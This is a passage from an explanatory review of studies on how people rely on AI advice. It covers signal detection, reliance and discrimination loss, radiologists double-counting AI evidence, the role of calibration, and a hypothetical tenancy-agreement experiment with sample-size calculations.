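The best remedy differed between datasets. On the hotel reviews, the AI was right 87% of the time and people working alone 51%, so people would have been much more accurate just by accepting more of its advice. On book reviews, the AI was right 84% of the time and people 88%. Their bias was already close to neutral, so they needed better sensitivity instead. Explanations did not consistently improve either measure.

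Averaging across people can make sensitivity look too low. Suppose one person follows 97.7% of right advice and 84.1% of wrong advice, and another follows 15.9% and 2.3% of each. Both have a sensitivity of 1, but their average rates, 56.8% and 43.2%, give a sensitivity of 0.34. Researchers therefore need either enough questions per person to estimate each person's sensitivity, or a statistical model that allows for differences between people.

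An AI system can also change how much evidence people require before they reach a conclusion. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) uses signal detection to study this shift and argues that measures of accuracy and reliance can miss it. In that study, expertise did not protect people from the shift.

### Measuring what each mistake costs

Signal detection measures how people respond to advice, but not how much their mistakes lower their score. The decision-theoretic framework by Guo and colleagues compares a person's score with two benchmarks. One is the score of someone who judges each disagreement as well as the available information allows. The other is the score of someone who follows the AI as often as the real person does, but chooses the best occasions to do so.

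Suppose there are 100 disagreements on two-option questions. On 60 of them, visible clues show that the AI has a 90% chance of being right. On the other 40, its chance is 20%.

| Strategy | Times the AI is followed | Expected right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Never follow the AI | 0 | 38 |
| Always follow the AI | 100 | 62 |
| Follow it whenever it is more likely to be right | 60 | 86 |
| Follow it 70 times, on the best 70 occasions | 70 | 80 |
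| A real user, who follows it on 50 of the 60 and 20 of the 40 | 70 | 66 |

The user gets 20 fewer right answers than a perfect judge. Six of these are lost by following the AI too often, which Guo and colleagues call reliance loss. The other 14 are discrimination loss, which comes from following it on the wrong occasions. Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the most that anyone could gain from combining the two sources, which is 24 here (86 minus 62), giving 25% and 58%. Persuading this user to follow the AI less often would therefore recover at most 6 answers, unless they also became better at choosing when to follow it.

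The framework can also show that an experiment is a poor test of teamwork. Guo and colleagues reanalysed Lai and Tan's experiment with hotel reviews and found that even a perfect judge would have done only slightly better than someone who always followed the AI, so participants had little chance to improve on the AI, whatever help they received. They also found that people who saw the model's accuracy had a smaller discrimination loss than those who saw a heat map, although their reliance loss was similar. Those who saw the model's accuracy may have combined this overall figure with their own confidence in each answer.

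The perfect judge's score is hard to estimate when every case is different, because nobody knows how much a person could have worked out from a particular review. Guo and colleagues used an upper limit that assumes the correct answer is knowable. This can exaggerate discrimination loss, but they confirmed their conclusions with a more cautious estimate. Discrimination loss can still have more than one cause, since people may misjudge either the AI's chance of being right or their own.

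### Radiologists who count the same evidence twice

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, estimated two separate mistakes in how professionals use AI predictions. They asked 227 radiologists to give the probability of various conditions in chest X-rays from past patients. Besides the X-ray, the radiologists saw AI predictions, the patient's clinical history, both or neither.

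The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists saw its predictions, they moved their estimates towards them, but on average their accuracy did not improve. The predictions made their estimates more accurate when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, and less accurate when the AI was uncertain. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI did not use, also made the radiologists' estimates more accurate.

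To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with someone who combines evidence correctly. Their model uses log-odds, a way of writing probabilities that lets us add independent pieces of evidence together.

log-odds with AI = b × AI's evidence + d × log-odds without AI

Someone who combines the evidence correctly gives the AI's evidence and their own a weight of 1 each (b = d = 1), and counts only what the AI's prediction adds to what they already know. The radiologists gave the AI's evidence a weight of 0.26 and their own a weight of 0.88. They also treated the AI's evidence as independent of theirs, although both came from the same X-ray.

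Suppose a radiologist thinks a patient has a 20% chance of pneumonia, and the AI's prediction taken alone would multiply the odds by four. If the AI's evidence were independent of the radiologist's, the right estimate would be 50%. With the weights above, the radiologist says 30%, which is too low. But if the AI has only picked up the same shadow the radiologist has already seen, its prediction adds nothing, so the estimate should stay at 20% and 30% is too high. The same habit can therefore lead a radiologist to rely on the AI too little in one case and too much in another.

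Agarwal and colleagues could tell the two mistakes apart because the mistakes lead to different results. People who give the AI too little weight, but otherwise combine the evidence correctly, should never do worse on average with its help. But the radiologists did worse with it when the AI was uncertain, which double counting can explain. The model with both mistakes also fitted the data better than models in which radiologists allowed for the overlap.

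Saving effort is an unlikely explanation, since AI predictions slowed the radiologists by about 4% and bonuses for accuracy made no significant difference. The radiologists could have given the AI little weight because they had a poor opinion of it or were attached to their own judgement, and Agarwal and colleagues don't claim to know which. They measured accuracy against the combined opinion of five experts, because many of the conditions have no definitive test.

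To estimate the weights, the researchers needed each radiologist's opinion of the same X-ray with and without AI. In one version of the experiment, radiologists saw the same patients in four sessions at least two weeks apart. AI predictions from earlier sessions did not detectably influence later estimates, so the gap seems to have been long enough for the radiologists to forget them. In another version, radiologists always judged the X-rays without AI before judging them with it.

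### Ability and knowing one's own ability

*The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI* (Caplin, Deming and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people use AI better when they know how good they are at a task. In the experiment, 732 participants looked at 160 photographs and stated the probability that the person in each was over 21, under a betting rule like the one above. Everyone judged half of the photographs without AI. For the other half, 493 randomly chosen participants also saw an AI's estimate.

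The photographs that everyone judged alone provided measures of ability and calibration. Ability was the share of faces a person correctly judged to be over or under 21. Calibration was how closely their average confidence matched that share. Someone who is right 65% of the time is well calibrated if their average confidence is 66%, but overconfident if it is 80%. On average, people's confidence was 10.6 percentage points higher than their accuracy.

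Working with the AI raised accuracy by 6.9 percentage points, from 65.5%. People with less ability gained more. Among people of equal ability, those whose calibration was one standard deviation better gained 1.35 points more. Less confident people lost more when the AI was wrong, and more confident people lost more when it was right. This is what we would expect if people compared the AI's ability with their own before deciding whether to follow it.

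These measures avoid a problem in the study of overestimation by He and colleagues, who compared people's self-assessments with scores that already included the effect of the AI's advice. Calibration was also unrelated to accuracy among people who never saw the AI, so it wasn't simply a sign of greater ability. But Caplin and colleagues randomly assigned only who saw the AI. Well-calibrated people may also be more careful, and so use any advice better. To show that calibration causes the gain, an experiment would have to improve some people's calibration.

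Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, found a similar pattern among Agarwal's 227 radiologists. AI raised their average accuracy of about 90% by only half a percentage point. Among radiologists of similar accuracy, those whose calibration was one standard deviation better gained about half a point more. Martin measured each radiologist's ability and calibration on other patients, so an unusually bad result on one case could not both lower measured ability and raise the apparent benefit of AI. The calibration result was not statistically significant in several alternative analyses, and Martin describes it as an association, not a causal effect.

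### An illustrative experiment

Researchers could test several causes together in one experiment. In a hypothetical example, participants read tenancy agreements and answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether the tenant may keep a dog. Easy agreements are one page long and have a clear clause. Laborious ones also have a clear clause, but it is somewhere in 20 pages. Ambiguous ones are one page long and have a clause that people interpret differently, although a court has settled its meaning. All participants see the same AI answers in the same wording, and 75% of the answers are right for each kind of agreement.

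The researchers randomly give or withhold four kinds of information:

- **Purpose:** the AI was built to help people who advise tenants.
- **Process:** it finds the relevant clause and compares it with past court rulings.
- **Performance:** it is right on 75% of each kind of agreement.
- **Feedback:** participants learn the correct answer after each practice question.

This creates 16 groups, and people in every group see all three kinds of agreement. After practice, a random half of the participants bet on the AI's accuracy and their own. Nobody receives feedback during the test. The advice appears immediately for half the questions and after the participant's own answer for the rest. A right answer pays one penny on some questions and 50 pence on others. A separate group answers every question without AI, to show which mistakes people would make anyway.

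| Possible cause | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Saving effort | When advice appears immediately, people accept more wrong answers on laborious agreements than on easy ones, but the gap shrinks at 50 pence | The gap is the same at both pay rates, even though people spend longer on the better-paid questions |
| Difficulty of choosing | Sensitivity is lower on ambiguous agreements, even at 50 pence | Sensitivity is as high on ambiguous agreements as on easy ones |
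| Beliefs about purpose | Learning the purpose changes both bets on the AI and acceptance of its advice | People remember the purpose, but acceptance doesn't change |
| Beliefs about process | Sensitivity rises if the information helps people spot errors, or acceptance of all advice rises if it only reassures them | Neither sensitivity nor acceptance changes |
| Beliefs about performance | Bets on the AI move towards 75%, and acceptance moves in the same direction | Bets move towards 75%, but acceptance doesn't change |
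| Lack of feedback | People who had feedback make more accurate bets, and their acceptance changes to match | Feedback changes neither bets nor acceptance |
| Misjudging one's own ability | When feedback corrects people's bets on themselves, overconfident people accept more advice and underconfident people accept less | Bets on themselves become more accurate, but acceptance doesn't change |

Several of these causes could operate together. Suppose people paid one penny accept 40% of the wrong advice on easy agreements and 60% on both laborious and ambiguous ones. If raising the pay to 50 pence lowers the rate to 45% on laborious agreements but leaves it at 60% on ambiguous ones, effort explains much of the gap between laborious and easy agreements and probably little of the gap between ambiguous and easy ones.

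The researchers measure the bets instead of assigning them. So if performance information changes both bets and acceptance, the result fits the idea that beliefs about accuracy matter, but it doesn't prove that the change in beliefs caused the change in acceptance. People also learn about both the AI and themselves from the feedback. To separate those effects, the researchers would need another group of people who learn only their own scores.

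The effect of one cause may also depend on another. For example, an accuracy figure should matter less to people who have already seen the AI's record through feedback. Such interactions are harder to detect than simple effects. To measure the figure's overall effect, researchers can compare the half of participants who see it with the half who don't. To measure its interaction with feedback, they have to estimate the figure's effect separately with and without feedback, then compare the two estimates. Each estimate uses only half of the participants, and the difference between them combines the uncertainty of both. That difference has twice the margin of error of the overall effect, so detecting an interaction takes four times as many people as detecting a simple effect of the same size.

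Suppose people's overreliance rates typically differ from the average by about 30 percentage points. An experiment would then need about 280 people for an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point effect of the accuracy figure. It would need about 1,130 for a 10-point interaction and about 4,500 for a 5-point one. Interactions are often smaller than simple effects. In Caplin and colleagues' experiment with 732 participants, the AI's average benefit was about 12 times its standard error, but the extra benefit for better-calibrated people was only 2.5 times its standard error.

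Testing every interaction could also produce false alarms. Difficulty and the four kinds of information form ten pairs. If no pair really interacted, ten independent tests at the usual 5% level would still have about a 40% chance of at least one significant result. The researchers should therefore choose one or two interactions before collecting data, and recruit enough people to test those.
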